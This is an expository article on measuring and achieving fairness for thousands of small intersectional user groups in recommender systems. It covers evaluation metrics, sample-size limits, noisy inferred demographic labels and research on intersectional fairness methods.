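# Fairness Across Thousands of Intersectional User Groups in Recommender Systems

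## Recommenders, user groups and measures of fairness

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items, such as songs, films, books or job openings, for a user from a catalogue too large to browse. Researchers who study fairness to users examine whether the quality of those lists depends on who the user is. They usually compare a few large groups, such as men and women, and can miss people whom the system serves badly.

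Suppose a music service has 100,000 women and 100,000 men among its listeners, and an engineer scores each listener's recommendations from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Women and men both average 0.40, but the 1,000 women who are over 50 and live in Peru average 0.10. The other 99,000 women average 0.403, so this group lowers the women's average by only 0.003, and a comparison by gender misses the disparity. Comparisons by age or country may miss it too, if enough other people over 50 and enough other listeners in Peru get good recommendations.

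Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found a similar pattern in an audit of about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's employment agency between September 2017 and September 2022. Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but women aged 46 to 55 reached the shortlist at only 0.77 times the rate of the comparison group, below the 0.80 that US practitioners use as a benchmark for adverse impact. The case is only loosely comparable because agency staff search a commercial platform and then choose the shortlist by hand, so the figure reflects both software and human judgement. The candidates are also the items on the list rather than the users who read it.

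### What a recommender takes in and what it returns

A recommender's main input is a table with one row per user and one column per item. A filled cell records either explicit feedback, such as a star rating, or implicit feedback, such as a click or a purchase, from which the system infers a preference. Nearly all the cells are empty. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) includes a job data set with 1.6 million applications from 321,000 users, about five per person, while the catalogue has almost 20,000 job titles even after cleaning. An empty cell is ambiguous because the user may have disliked the item or never seen it.

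The system predicts the empty cells. The most common approach, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) describes several versions, of which matrix factorisation is the easiest to follow. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. To predict a score, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It adjusts the numbers until these scores roughly match the filled cells. With two numbers each, a listener at (0.9, 0.2) and a song at (0.8, 0.5) get a predicted score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The same calculation gives a score for a song the listener has never played. Newer systems use deep neural networks, or give a large language model the user's history and ask it for suggestions.

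Everyone who played a song helps to set that song's numbers, so each listener's recommendations depend on other people's data. This helps users with many like-minded neighbours more than users with few. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) starts from the resulting problem that an algorithm that ignores groups and optimises for the average user gives little weight to niche preferences.

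After predicting a score for every item, the system sorts the items from highest to lowest, usually leaving out those it has already shown, and displays the first K. Screens are small, so K is typically between 1 and 20.

### Scoring one user's list

Researchers mostly judge these lists offline, using existing data. They train the system on one part of each user's history, hold back another part, preferably the most recent, and check whether the list contains the held-back items. Only those items count as relevant, so a song the listener would have loved but never came across counts as irrelevant. Offline scores therefore tend to understate quality.

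Recall at K is the share of a user's relevant items that appear in the first K places of the recommendation list. If a listener has three relevant songs in the held-back data, and two of them appear second and fifth in a list of five, recall at 5 is 2/3, or about 0.67.

Recall ignores order within the list. A listener who gives up after the second song never hears the fifth, and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes account of that by giving less credit for hits further down. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for the relevance of the item in each position, here 1 or 0. The discounted gain of the list is

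DCG at K = r₁/log₂(2) + r₂/log₂(3) + … + r_K/log₂(K + 1).

For the same five songs:

| Position | Relevant? | Weight, 1/log₂(position + 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | no | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 0.431 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The total is 1.018. The best possible list would put all three relevant songs at the top and score 1.000 + 0.631 + 0.500 = 2.131. NDCG is the ratio of these two scores, 1.018 / 2.131 = 0.48. If the two hits moved up to positions 1 and 2, NDCG would rise to 0.77 but recall would stay at 0.67.

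The choice between recall and NDCG can matter when groups differ in how much they use a service. A listener with 20 relevant songs cannot score above 0.25 on recall at 5, because the list holds only five songs. NDCG avoids this ceiling because it compares the list with an ideal list that is also five songs long.

Recall and NDCG are quality scores that measure how well the system served one user, and an analyst can average either over a group. Typical values are low. Rampisela and colleagues tested four open language models as recommenders with lists of ten, and the best average NDCG was 0.46 for music artists, 0.23 for films and 0.05 for jobs. On the film data, even the best model put a relevant title in the top ten for only 38% of users, and the rest scored zero. A group's average is therefore often a mean of many zeros and a few high scores, and in a small group one or two users can change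 it a lot.

### Attributes, groups and shares

An attribute is a recorded or inferred property of a user. *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a survey by Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), lists gender, race, age, location, education and income among the common ones. Researchers also compute attributes from behaviour, such as whether a user is active or inactive. The survey found no paper that checked how reliable these computed attributes were.

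Recorded attributes also have gaps. In a widely used data set of 120,322 users of the music service Last.fm, 46% give their country, 46% their gender and 62% their age, according to *Listener Modeling and Context-aware Music Recommendation Based on Country Archetypes* (2020). So at most 46% of those users can be assigned to a group defined by all three attributes.

An intersectional group consists of all users who share the same values on two or more attributes. A woman over 50 in Peru belongs to the groups of women, people over 50 and users in Peru, and also to the much smaller group defined by all three attributes. The group share is the fraction of all users who belong to a group. For a live service, it is often more useful to measure what Ling and Ziani call the arrival rate, which is the probability that the next user to arrive belongs to the group. This rate determines how quickly the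 system gathers data about the group.

User groups can differ greatly in size. Rampisela and colleagues sorted 16,611 Last.fm users by two genders, three age bands and five world regions. Of the 30 possible combinations, 29 contained users. The largest group had 4,260 users (26%) and the smallest had one (0.006%). Using countries instead of regions, and narrower age bands, would produce thousands of combinations.

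### Three aims

Once every user has a quality score, there are at least three things a fair system might try to achieve with it.

Group fairness means that average quality is similar across groups. Analysts usually measure it with a disparity score, a single number for how much the averages differ, such as the best group's average minus the worst group's. Another aim is to raise the worst-served group's average as high as possible, regardless of the gap. Deldjoo and colleagues trace this aim to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off.

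Individual fairness requires similar recommendation quality across individual users rather than groups. Its original definition required a system to treat similar people similarly. But researchers disagree on how to measure similarity between people, and Rampisela notes that many measures for recommenders omit the similarity condition and compare every user with every other.

A small invented example shows how the aims come apart. Three systems each serve four users, two in each of two groups.

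| System | Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 2 | Gap between group averages | Worst group's average | Gap between best and worst user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Someone who wants equal group averages would find A and C equally acceptable. Someone who cares about the worst-off group would pick B, because the worse-off group under B does better than either group under A. Someone who wants individual fairness would pick C, although every user would be better off under B.

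If recommendation quality is equal for all individuals, average quality is also equal for all possible groups, which is attractive when there could be thousands of them. But equal group averages do not guarantee equal quality for individuals. Under A, the two groups have exactly equal averages, yet half the users in each get almost nothing.

### Intersectionality, from law to computer science

The American law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which discusses court cases that Black women had brought against their employers. The best known is a suit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before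 1964, although they were white. It told the plaintiffs to pursue race discrimination in a separate case, and it refused to consider the two together because it feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In another case, against Hughes Helicopters, the court let the plaintiff use statistics only on Black women, and Crenshaw points out that this left a sample too small to prove anything. The multiplying groups and small samples are also problems in recommender data.

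Crenshaw argued that the combined experience of racism and sexism is greater than their sum, and that the law's whole framework needed rethinking. Computer scientists took a narrower requirement from this argument. Two early papers, *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) and *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), set mathematical conditions that a system should meet at the intersections of protected attributes such as gender and race. This reading became standard. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and found that they overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to optimising fairness metrics over demographic subgroups, with little on social context or power. There is disagreement over whether the narrower requirement is enough, but unlike Crenshaw's broader argument, it can be tested with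 a recommender's logs.

### How far recommender research has taken this up

Recommender research was slow to adopt even the narrow version. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), most studies of fairness to users up to then had considered a single attribute, or had taken age and gender one at a time. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), for example, found better recommendations for men than for women in both Last.fm data and MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. On most metrics, it also found differences between groups of countries in the Last.fm data. As a control, it grouped users by the last digit of their user ID and found no differences. The gender and country results are solid evidence of unequal service, but they come from separate comparisons, so they don't show how women in any particular country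 fared.

Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed 157 papers, the earliest from 2017. The papers most often addressed group fairness, less often individual fairness, and very rarely both. The reviewers concluded that intersections had been "largely overlooked" and knew of one exception, a study of gender and skin colour in conversational recommendation. Their search relied mainly on keywords in paper titles, so it could have missed some work, though probably not a whole line of research.

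The survey also shows other weaknesses in the evidence. More than a third of the papers used MovieLens data, some versions of which contain no sensitive attributes. Of 83 technical papers, six involved human participants and three reported field tests. The survey's strongest criticism is that authors seldom explain why a given gap would be unfair. For example, active users tend to get better recommendations because they supply more data, and it is not clear that this is unfair to anyone.

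Researchers have since paid more attention to intersections. *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) studies unequal quality across combinations of user and item groups. Ling and Ziani model a recommender that learns over time from users who belong to several overlapping groups. Rampisela and colleagues measured fairness across intersectional groups in three data sets, which had 12, 29 and 36 groups, far fewer than thousands. Even with so few groups, the median group in the job data had only seven test users.

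## How groups multiply and data per group runs out

A few attributes can produce thousands of groups. Suppose a service with a million users records three gender categories, six age bands, 50 regions and ten languages. These combine into 3 × 6 × 50 × 10 = 9,000 possible groups, with an average of about 111 users each. Adding an attribute with two values, such as a free or paid subscription, would double the number of groups and halve the average.

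*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar count for a fairness audit in Europe. Three attributes with two values each, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities make 2,592 groups. The count leaves out age, and six age bands would raise the total to 15,552.

These counts cover only the finest groups, which fix a value for every attribute. An analyst may also care about broader groups, such as women over 50 in any region. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* gives a formula for the total number of groups when all attributes have the same number of values. The same reasoning works when those numbers differ. Each attribute either takes one of its values or is left unspecified, so the example has 4 × 7 × 51 × 11 − 1 = 15,707 groups, excluding the group of all users.

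### Skewed group sizes

The average of 111 users per group is misleading because categories differ so much in size. Suppose the most common gender, age band, region and language contain 50%, 30%, 20% and 60% of users. If the attributes are independent, the shares multiply, and the intersection contains 1.8% of users, or 18,000 of the million. If the rarest categories contain 1%, 3%, 0.2% and 1% of users, their intersection has an expected share of 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.000000006, or 0.006 users in a million. The service would need about 167 million users for the expected number in this group to reach one.

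Real attributes are rarely independent, so some groups are much larger than this multiplication suggests and others are smaller. In the example, the rarest region has 2,000 users and the rarest language has 10,000, so only 20 people would belong to both if the two were independent. If most people in that region speak that language, the group might have 1,800 people instead. But that leaves fewer speakers for the other 49 regions, so the groups there become even smaller.

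Ten two-valued attributes produce 1,024 groups, and *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) notes that at least one of them is very likely to have few or no people in the data. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* shows that in US census data, the number of people per group falls as attributes are added, especially for the smallest group. For this reason, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) argues that analysts cannot just treat each intersection as a new attribute value and reuse methods designed for a few large groups.

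### Few observations per item

Recommender data is sparse in a second way, because each user has interacted with only a tiny part of the catalogue. Users in the job data that Rampisela and colleagues used averaged about five applications each, so a group of 111 users would make about 555. Even if each application were for a different title, more than 97% of the almost 20,000 titles would have no application from the group.

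Film data are much denser, but small groups still have too little. The MovieLens version in the same study has a million ratings from about 6,000 users. A group of 31 average users would supply roughly 5,200 ratings for about 3,000 films. That is fewer than two per film, and most of the ratings would be for popular films.

Evaluation reduces the data further. Rampisela and colleagues started with 321,000 job seekers and ended with 523 test users. They removed people with a missing attribute, then people and job titles with fewer than five interactions. They split the rest by date and could test only people with enough applications before the split and at least one after it. Other designs would keep more users, but any offline test needs people with some history to learn from and some to hold back for testing.

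### What a shared model can and cannot borrow

A model trained only on a small group would have little chance of making good recommendations. Suppose matrix factorisation uses ten numbers for each user and each job title. For 111 users and 20,000 titles, it would have to learn about 201,000 numbers from 555 applications. If the service instead trains one model on all its users, a million people make five million applications, or 250 per title on average. The model can then learn the numbers for each title from other people's applications, and has only ten more to learn for each member of the small group.

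*Adaptive Matrix Completion for the Users and the Items in Tail* (2019) cites a result that recovering a full table of scores for n users and n items, where the scores follow r underlying patterns, takes on the order of n × r × log(n) filled cells. For 10,000 users, 10,000 items and ten patterns, that is about 920,000 of the 100 million cells, or less than 1%, ignoring a constant factor. The result assumes that the filled cells are a uniform random sample. In practice, people choose what to play or rate, and rare users and niche items have far fewer filled cells than average.

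A recommender can learn about a small group from the data of other groups with similar tastes. If older women in Peru like many of the same records as younger Peruvians, the younger listeners' data will help the model recommend music to the older women. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) similarly says that a classifier can learn about Black women from data on Black men, but only in very specific circumstances.

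Tastes particular to the intersection are harder to learn because few other users provide evidence about them. *Beyond Parity* (2017) shows how matrix factorisation can become unfair even when every rating is accurate. One cause is that some types of user are rare, and another is that different types tend to rate different items. The paper's example is an intersectional group, women who succeed in science and engineering. They are a minority among women, and the recommender knows a student's gender but not whether she succeeds in those subjects.

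*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) mathematically analyzes an extreme case in which a recommender predicts a score of zero for everything a minority likes. The algorithm fits the simplest set of patterns to the filled cells of the user-item table. If the minority's preferences differ from the mainstream and few of its members are in the data, the simplest fit can be one that predicts these zeros. The system then stops recommending those items, so it gets no feedback that could correct the error.

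Recommenders can also misjudge users with mixed tastes. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) used synthetic data in which each minority user liked a minority topic and one mainstream topic equally. About 45% of these users' ideal recommendations came from the minority topic, but more than 99% of the model's recommendations did. The model represented each user with a single list of numbers, which could not be close to both topics because the model had placed them far apart. The data were built to bring out this effect, so the error may differ in size on a live service.

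More data from each user does not necessarily help. *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems* (2022) tested four algorithms on music, film, book and anime data. Users with little interest in popular items got significantly worse recommendations than others, although they tended to have long histories. This was probably because few other users had similar tastes.

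### How many users a reliable average needs

Borrowing can improve a small group's recommendations, but a plain group average still uses only the scores of the group's own users. (Pooled estimates, which a later section covers, relax this.) The average depends on which users happen to be in the data, and the standard error gives the typical size of this sampling noise:

standard error = spread of individual scores / √(number of users).

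For the best model that Rampisela and colleagues tested on MovieLens, NDCG averaged 0.23 across users, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The median intersectional group had 31 users, which gives a standard error of 0.33/√31, or about 0.06. A group of that size that the system serves as well as everyone else would score within 1.96 standard errors of the average, or between 0.11 and 0.35, about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error requires four times as many users.

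Suppose an analyst wants to detect a group whose true average is 0.02 below the overall average, which the analyst already knows precisely. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time and detect a real shortfall of this size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. The required group size follows in four steps:

1. To limit false alarms to 5%, the analyst flags a group only if its measured average is more than 1.96 standard errors from the overall average.
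2. If the true shortfall were exactly 1.96 standard errors, noise would push the measured average past that threshold only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true shortfall must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in total.
3. The standard error can therefore be at most 0.02/2.80, or about 0.0071.
4. The group needs (0.33 × 2.80/0.02)² = 46.2² users, or about 2,100.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the general sample size formula. The formula was written for comparing two groups under a binary classifier, but the same reasoning applies to average NDCG scores. If neither group's average is known in advance and both have a spread of 0.33, each group needs about 4,300 users.

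The same calculation gives the smallest shortfall that an analyst can expect to detect at each group size:

| Users in the group | Standard error | Smallest shortfall detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 31 | 0.059 | 0.17 |
| 111 | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| 2,134 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

A group of seven is too small for this test even if every recommendation it gets is useless, because the test needs a shortfall of 0.35 and the overall average is only 0.23. At 111 users, the average group size in the example, the system would have to serve the group more than a third worse than average for the test to reliably detect it. Detecting a shortfall of 0.02 takes 2,134 users, and a million users can fill at most 468 groups of that size. At least 94% of the 9,000 groups are therefore too small to reliably detect such a shortfall from their own data.

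The figures for the smallest groups are rough because the formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve. About 62% of MovieLens users scored zero even under the best model, so seven randomly chosen users would all score zero about 4% of the time without any unfairness. Himmelreich and colleagues describe the extreme case in classification, where a model's accuracy for a group of one person can only be 0 or 1.

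*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), also about classification, computes how high a group's share of negative decisions must be, given the group's size, to count as evidence of disadvantage. Some groups are too small to provide such evidence. In a simplified example, a classifier that refuses half of all applicants will refuse all four members of a group of four about 6% of the time by chance, so no result from that group can be statistically significant at the 5% level.

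### Missing attributes

So far the example assumes that the service knows everyone's attributes. In the Last.fm data, fewer than half of users give their country, and fewer than half give their gender. If the gaps in country, gender and age were unrelated, only 13% of users would have all three. The true figure is probably higher, since someone who fills in one field is likely to fill in others, but adding more attributes can only reduce the share of users who give them all.

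Race is especially hard to obtain. LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for about 6% of its US members, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a group of 111 would include about seven people whose race or ethnicity is known. Members who chose to answer may also differ from those who didn't. The LinkedIn team tried to correct for this with standard statistical adjustments. The corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias but not the right size, so the team dropped the approach.

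Privacy protection can add errors. Before using the self-reported answers, LinkedIn randomly changes about 5% of them so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said. With six categories, this moves about 1% of the people outside any given category into it. For a category that holds 0.7% of respondents, only about 39% of the people assigned to it after this step would actually belong there. An analyst who knows the rate of random changes can correct an average for them, but the correction adds noise, especially for the smallest categories.

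### Inferred attributes

Many companies and researchers infer attributes instead. Suppose a system infers four attributes, each with 90% accuracy. If the errors are independent, all four are right for about 66% of users (0.9⁴). That share is 90% if the errors all fall on the same users, and 60% if no user has more than one error.

Errors tend to cluster in particular groups. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* compared three tools that guess gender from names and found that keeping only the confident guesses, a common precaution, disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries. An analyst who did this before grouping users by gender and region would lose a far larger share of users from some intersections than from others.

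Rarity causes a larger problem than you would expect from the 66%. Among a million users, a group with a 0.1% share has 1,000 members. If the inference finds 90% of them and wrongly labels only 1% of everyone else, it labels 900 members and 9,990 other people. Only about 8% of the 10,890 people it labels belong to the group.

Suppose also that the true members average 0.10 in quality and everyone else averages 0.40. If the labelling errors are unrelated to quality, the labelled group averages about 0.375, so the measured gap is about 0.025 instead of the true 0.30. The standard error will be small because the labelled group has almost 11,000 users, and the analyst may be confident in a badly wrong estimate.

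One way to reduce this problem is to keep the uncertainty in the labels. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes LinkedIn's version, which uses a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname in the US census. It then multiplies each category's probability by the share of that category's population living in the person's postal area, and rescales the results to add up to one. In an invented example in the paper, BISG gives someone called Johnson in a Puerto Rican postal area an 89% probability of being Hispanic. The method assumes surname and place are unrelated within each racial category, which is often untrue. Researchers have also found that it works less well for younger people.

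LinkedIn counts each person towards every group's average in proportion to their probability of belonging to that group, rather than assigning them to a single category. Someone with a 50% probability of belonging to each of two groups counts half in both, which pulls the two averages together. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that measured gaps shrink towards zero when many people's probabilities are split like this.

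Researchers found no statistically significant racial differences in two LinkedIn ranking systems, one that recommends items to members and one that ranks members. But they treated overlapping confidence intervals as a sign of low bias, and two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. The intervals also account for sampling noise but not for errors in the inferred race. For the system that ranks members, they merged six racial categories into two because their test needed enough adjacent pairs from every combination of groups. These results make a large gap between broad racial groups less likely, but they provide little evidence about small groups and none about intersectional ones.

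### What noisy labels do to audits and rankings

Most research on noisy group labels comes from outside recommendation, but it concerns the same kind of averages. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) found that errors in BISG generally make disparities look smaller than they are. They proposed a correction that assumes surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are accounted for. On North Carolina voter records, the correction cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

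Inferred labels can also exaggerate a gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reviews studies of mortgage lending that used inferred race. Some overestimated racial disparities, while others underestimated them. So an analyst can't assume that the true gap is at least as large as the one measured with inferred labels.

The direction depends on how labelling errors relate to the outcome. This relationship is a particular concern when the labels come from the same behaviour a recommender learns from. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025), for example, uses language models to infer a user's gender from the films they have watched. A woman whose tastes are unusual for women is more likely to be mislabelled, and may also get worse recommendations. If so, the measured average for women would leave out some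 of the worst-served women.

Inference is also least accurate for some of the smallest groups. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, report how well BISG ranks true members of a category above non-members, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BISG scores 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest US racial and ethnic groups, but only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. In their simulations of a binary classifier, sampling noise was usually a bigger problem than labelling bias, and they expect the same for very small groups. More data reduces the noise but not the labelling bias, so a company that spends years collecting data on enough users may still get a precise but biased estimate.

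Systems that act on inferred labels can do direct harm. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested a LinkedIn algorithm that reorders a list of people so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the population. They ran it on lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians, using race and gender inferred from names or faces. The groups are intersectional, but they are made up of the people being ranked rather than users.

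With accurate labels, the algorithm brought each group's share close to its target. With inferred labels, the results were often much closer to the original unfair list, and one method made the chess ranking less fair than before. That method mislabelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men. The algorithm counted them towards the Hispanic share, and actual Hispanic men ended up less represented than in the original list. Among the founders, all five people labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian men. The rankings' overall quality scores barely changed, so an engineer watching only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

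The race labels in this study are themselves uncertain, because the standard was crowd workers' impressions of photographs. The researchers also removed every group that made up less than 1% of a list. In the service with 9,000 groups, the average share is about 0.01%, so nearly all of its groups would fall below that cutoff.

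## Why checking one attribute at a time misses intersections

Intersections are hard to measure because the groups are small, so analysts often check one attribute at a time. Men and women, or six age bands, each have many users, so their averages contain little sampling noise. But those averages can be equal even when the service works poorly for half its users.

Suppose a film service has 4,000 users, 1,000 in each combination of gender and age, with these average quality scores:

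| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Men | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An analyst may find no difference between women and men, or between younger and older users, even when older women and younger men get almost no useful recommendations. Younger women and older men get better ones, so the averages for each attribute come out equal.

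Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their example is a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If race and gender are evenly split and unrelated, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women or white men. This can happen without anyone intending it, and in their experiments, standard training methods produced similar violations on real classification data.

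Single-attribute averages leave most of the group averages undetermined. Given the averages in the table, younger women must score the same as older men, and older women the same as younger men, but the difference between the two pairs isn't limited. The service with 9,000 groups has 3 + 6 + 50 + 10 = 69 single-attribute averages. Only 66 of them are independent, because each attribute's averages must combine to the same overall figure. That leaves 8,934 independent ways for the 9,000 group averages to vary without changing any single-attribute average.

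In the earlier example, women over 50 in Peru were too few to move the women's average by more than 0.003, but an analyst with enough users could in principle detect that shift. Single-attribute checks would miss the gap in the table however much data the analyst had, because a well-served group exactly offsets each badly served one.

### A measurement on film ratings

*Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* gives an invented example of how a recommender can look fair by gender and by genre but fail some combinations of the two. Of 100 men, 90 like horror films and ten like romance, while 100 women have the opposite tastes. The system recommends one horror film to each man and one romance to each woman. It satisfies 90% of each gender, and each genre reaches 90 of its 100 fans. But the ten women who like horror and the ten men who like romance get nothing they want.

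The researchers then looked for the pattern in MovieLens. They kept only children's and horror films, which left 4,403 users, 568 films and 144,420 interactions, and trained a standard recommender five times. Recall at 20 was 0.5070 for women and 0.5018 for men, so checking by gender would have shown no problem.

They also calculated a score for each combination of gender and genre. The score for women and horror, for example, is the average recall on horror films among women with at least one held-back horror film. The four scores ranged from 0.4125 for women and horror to 0.5215 for women and children's films, so the highest was about 26% above the lowest. Women's overall average looked fine even though they had both the lowest and the highest score.

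The next step was to test three existing fairness methods. FairNeg is designed to equalize recall across item groups by changing which unwatched films the model uses as negative examples in training. StreamDRO concentrates training on badly served user groups. MultiFR is meant to balance recommendation quality across users with exposure across items.

| Users and films | Standard training | FairNeg | StreamDRO | MultiFR |
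|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, children's | 0.5215 | 0.5042 | 0.5202 | 0.5151 |
| Men, children's | 0.4669 | 0.4490 | 0.4696 | 0.4671 |
| Women, horror | 0.4125 | 0.4258 | 0.4121 | below 0.4125 |
| Men, horror | 0.4814 | 0.4956 | 0.4816 | 0.4809 |

Each method lowered the score of at least one of the two combinations that were lowest-scoring at the start. FairNeg cut the gap between the genres from 0.034 to 0.0015 by improving recommendations of horror films and worsening those of children's films for both genders. This hurt men looking for children's films, who were already badly served, and helped men looking for horror, who were already well served. FairNeg still helped somewhat overall, narrowing the range of scores across the four combinations from 0.109 to 0.078.

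StreamDRO and MultiFR both lowered the score for women and horror, the worst of the four. StreamDRO lowered it by only 0.0004, which is too small to count as harm, so it is fairer to conclude that StreamDRO had almost no effect on the crossed gap. You would expect this from a method that works on gender when the genders are already equal.

The same paper has larger tests, with six film genres, four music genres and four news channels. Under standard training on the music data, the worst quarter of combinations averaged a recall of 0.054, while the average user got 0.148. Most of this unevenness came from the items. For a given gender, the standard deviation across music genres was 34% of the mean. For a given genre, the standard deviation across genders was only 8%. The film and news data showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Anyone mainly interested in fairness to users should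 therefore not read the whole spread as unequal treatment of men and women. (The paper also proposes a training method, ITFR, that works on the combinations directly, which a later section covers.)

### Treating each intersection as one more group

These combinations cross one user attribute with one item attribute, so they are not intersectional groups. P user groups and Q item groups make P × Q cells. A woman who likes both horror and children's films counts in two cells but belongs to only one group defined by gender, age and country. Crossing 9,000 intersectional user groups with six genres would make 54,000 cells.

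*Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* describes purely user-side intersections as an easier problem, because an engineer can treat them as a new way of grouping users and apply existing methods for user fairness. This is formally correct. If a single attribute with the values "younger woman", "older woman", "younger man" and "older man" replaces gender and age, every definition and algorithm for user groups still applies. This would work well in the two-by-two example, because each group has 1,000 users.

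With thousands of groups, the relabelling doesn't supply the missing data. A method that concentrates training on badly served groups must first identify them, but at least 94% of the 9,000 groups are too small for a shortfall of 0.02 to be detected.

The paper's experiments never test this problem. Each has at most 12 cells, and even the smallest cell has about 2,000 interactions in the news data, 7,900 in the film data and 23,000 in the music data. An average group of 111 job seekers would have about 555 interactions. The paper acknowledges the problem but leaves it to other research.

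Relabelling also discards information about which attributes the groups share. With 9,000 unrelated labels, an algorithm treats women over 50 in Peru as no more similar to women over 50 in Chile than to teenage boys in Norway. Methods that learn about small groups from similar ones need this information.

### When single attributes are enough

Single-attribute results can sometimes determine what happens at the intersections. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* works out when this is true for classifiers. It measures unfairness as the ratio between the highest and lowest rates of an outcome across groups. In a recommender, the outcome could be a "hit", meaning that a user's list contains at least one relevant item.

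For a single outcome such as a hit, two conditions are enough:

1. The attributes are unrelated among all users.
2. The attributes are also unrelated among the users who get a hit.

To see why, start from the fact that a group's hit rate equals the overall hit rate multiplied by the group's share of the users with hits and divided by its share of all users. If gender and age are unrelated in both populations, each of these shares is a product of a gender share and an age share. The hit rate then splits into separate factors for gender and age:

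group's hit rate = overall rate × (gender's rate / overall rate) × (age band's rate / overall rate).

Suppose the overall hit rate is 0.40, with rates of 0.36 for women, 0.44 for men, 0.32 for older users and 0.48 for younger ones. If the gender and age effects multiply, the rate is 0.40 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288 for older women and 0.40 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 0.528 for younger men. The ratio between them is 1.83, which is the gender ratio (1.22) times the age ratio (1.5). An analyst could calculate it from the single-attribute rates without measuring older women separately. The paper uses logarithms of the ratios so that the single-attribute figures add instead of multiplying.

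The first condition is not enough, because fairness gerrymandering can happen even when attributes are independent. In the film service at the start of this section, gender and age are unrelated among all users. But if the scores are hit rates, younger women and older men make up 97.5% of the users with hits, so the second condition fails badly. The paper gives a milder counterexample with hit rates of 75% and 25%, where there is no gap on either attribute alone but the rates of the crossed groups differ by a factor of three.

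The paper's main result covers every outcome, so the second condition must also hold among users without hits. If gender and age were both related to getting a hit, but unrelated to each other among hits and among misses, they would have to be related in the overall population, which violates the first condition. So with only two outcomes, at most one attribute can be related to getting a hit. The paper describes the conditions as too strong to expect in practice.

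They therefore derive a bound for cases in which the conditions hold only roughly:

log of the crossed ratio ≤ sum of the single-attribute log ratios + 2√2 × s/√δ.

Here s measures how far the data depart from the two conditions, and is zero when both hold exactly. The bound covers all but a share δ of comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of people with the same outcome. An advantage is that the error in estimating s depends on the total number of people in the data, not the number in each group.

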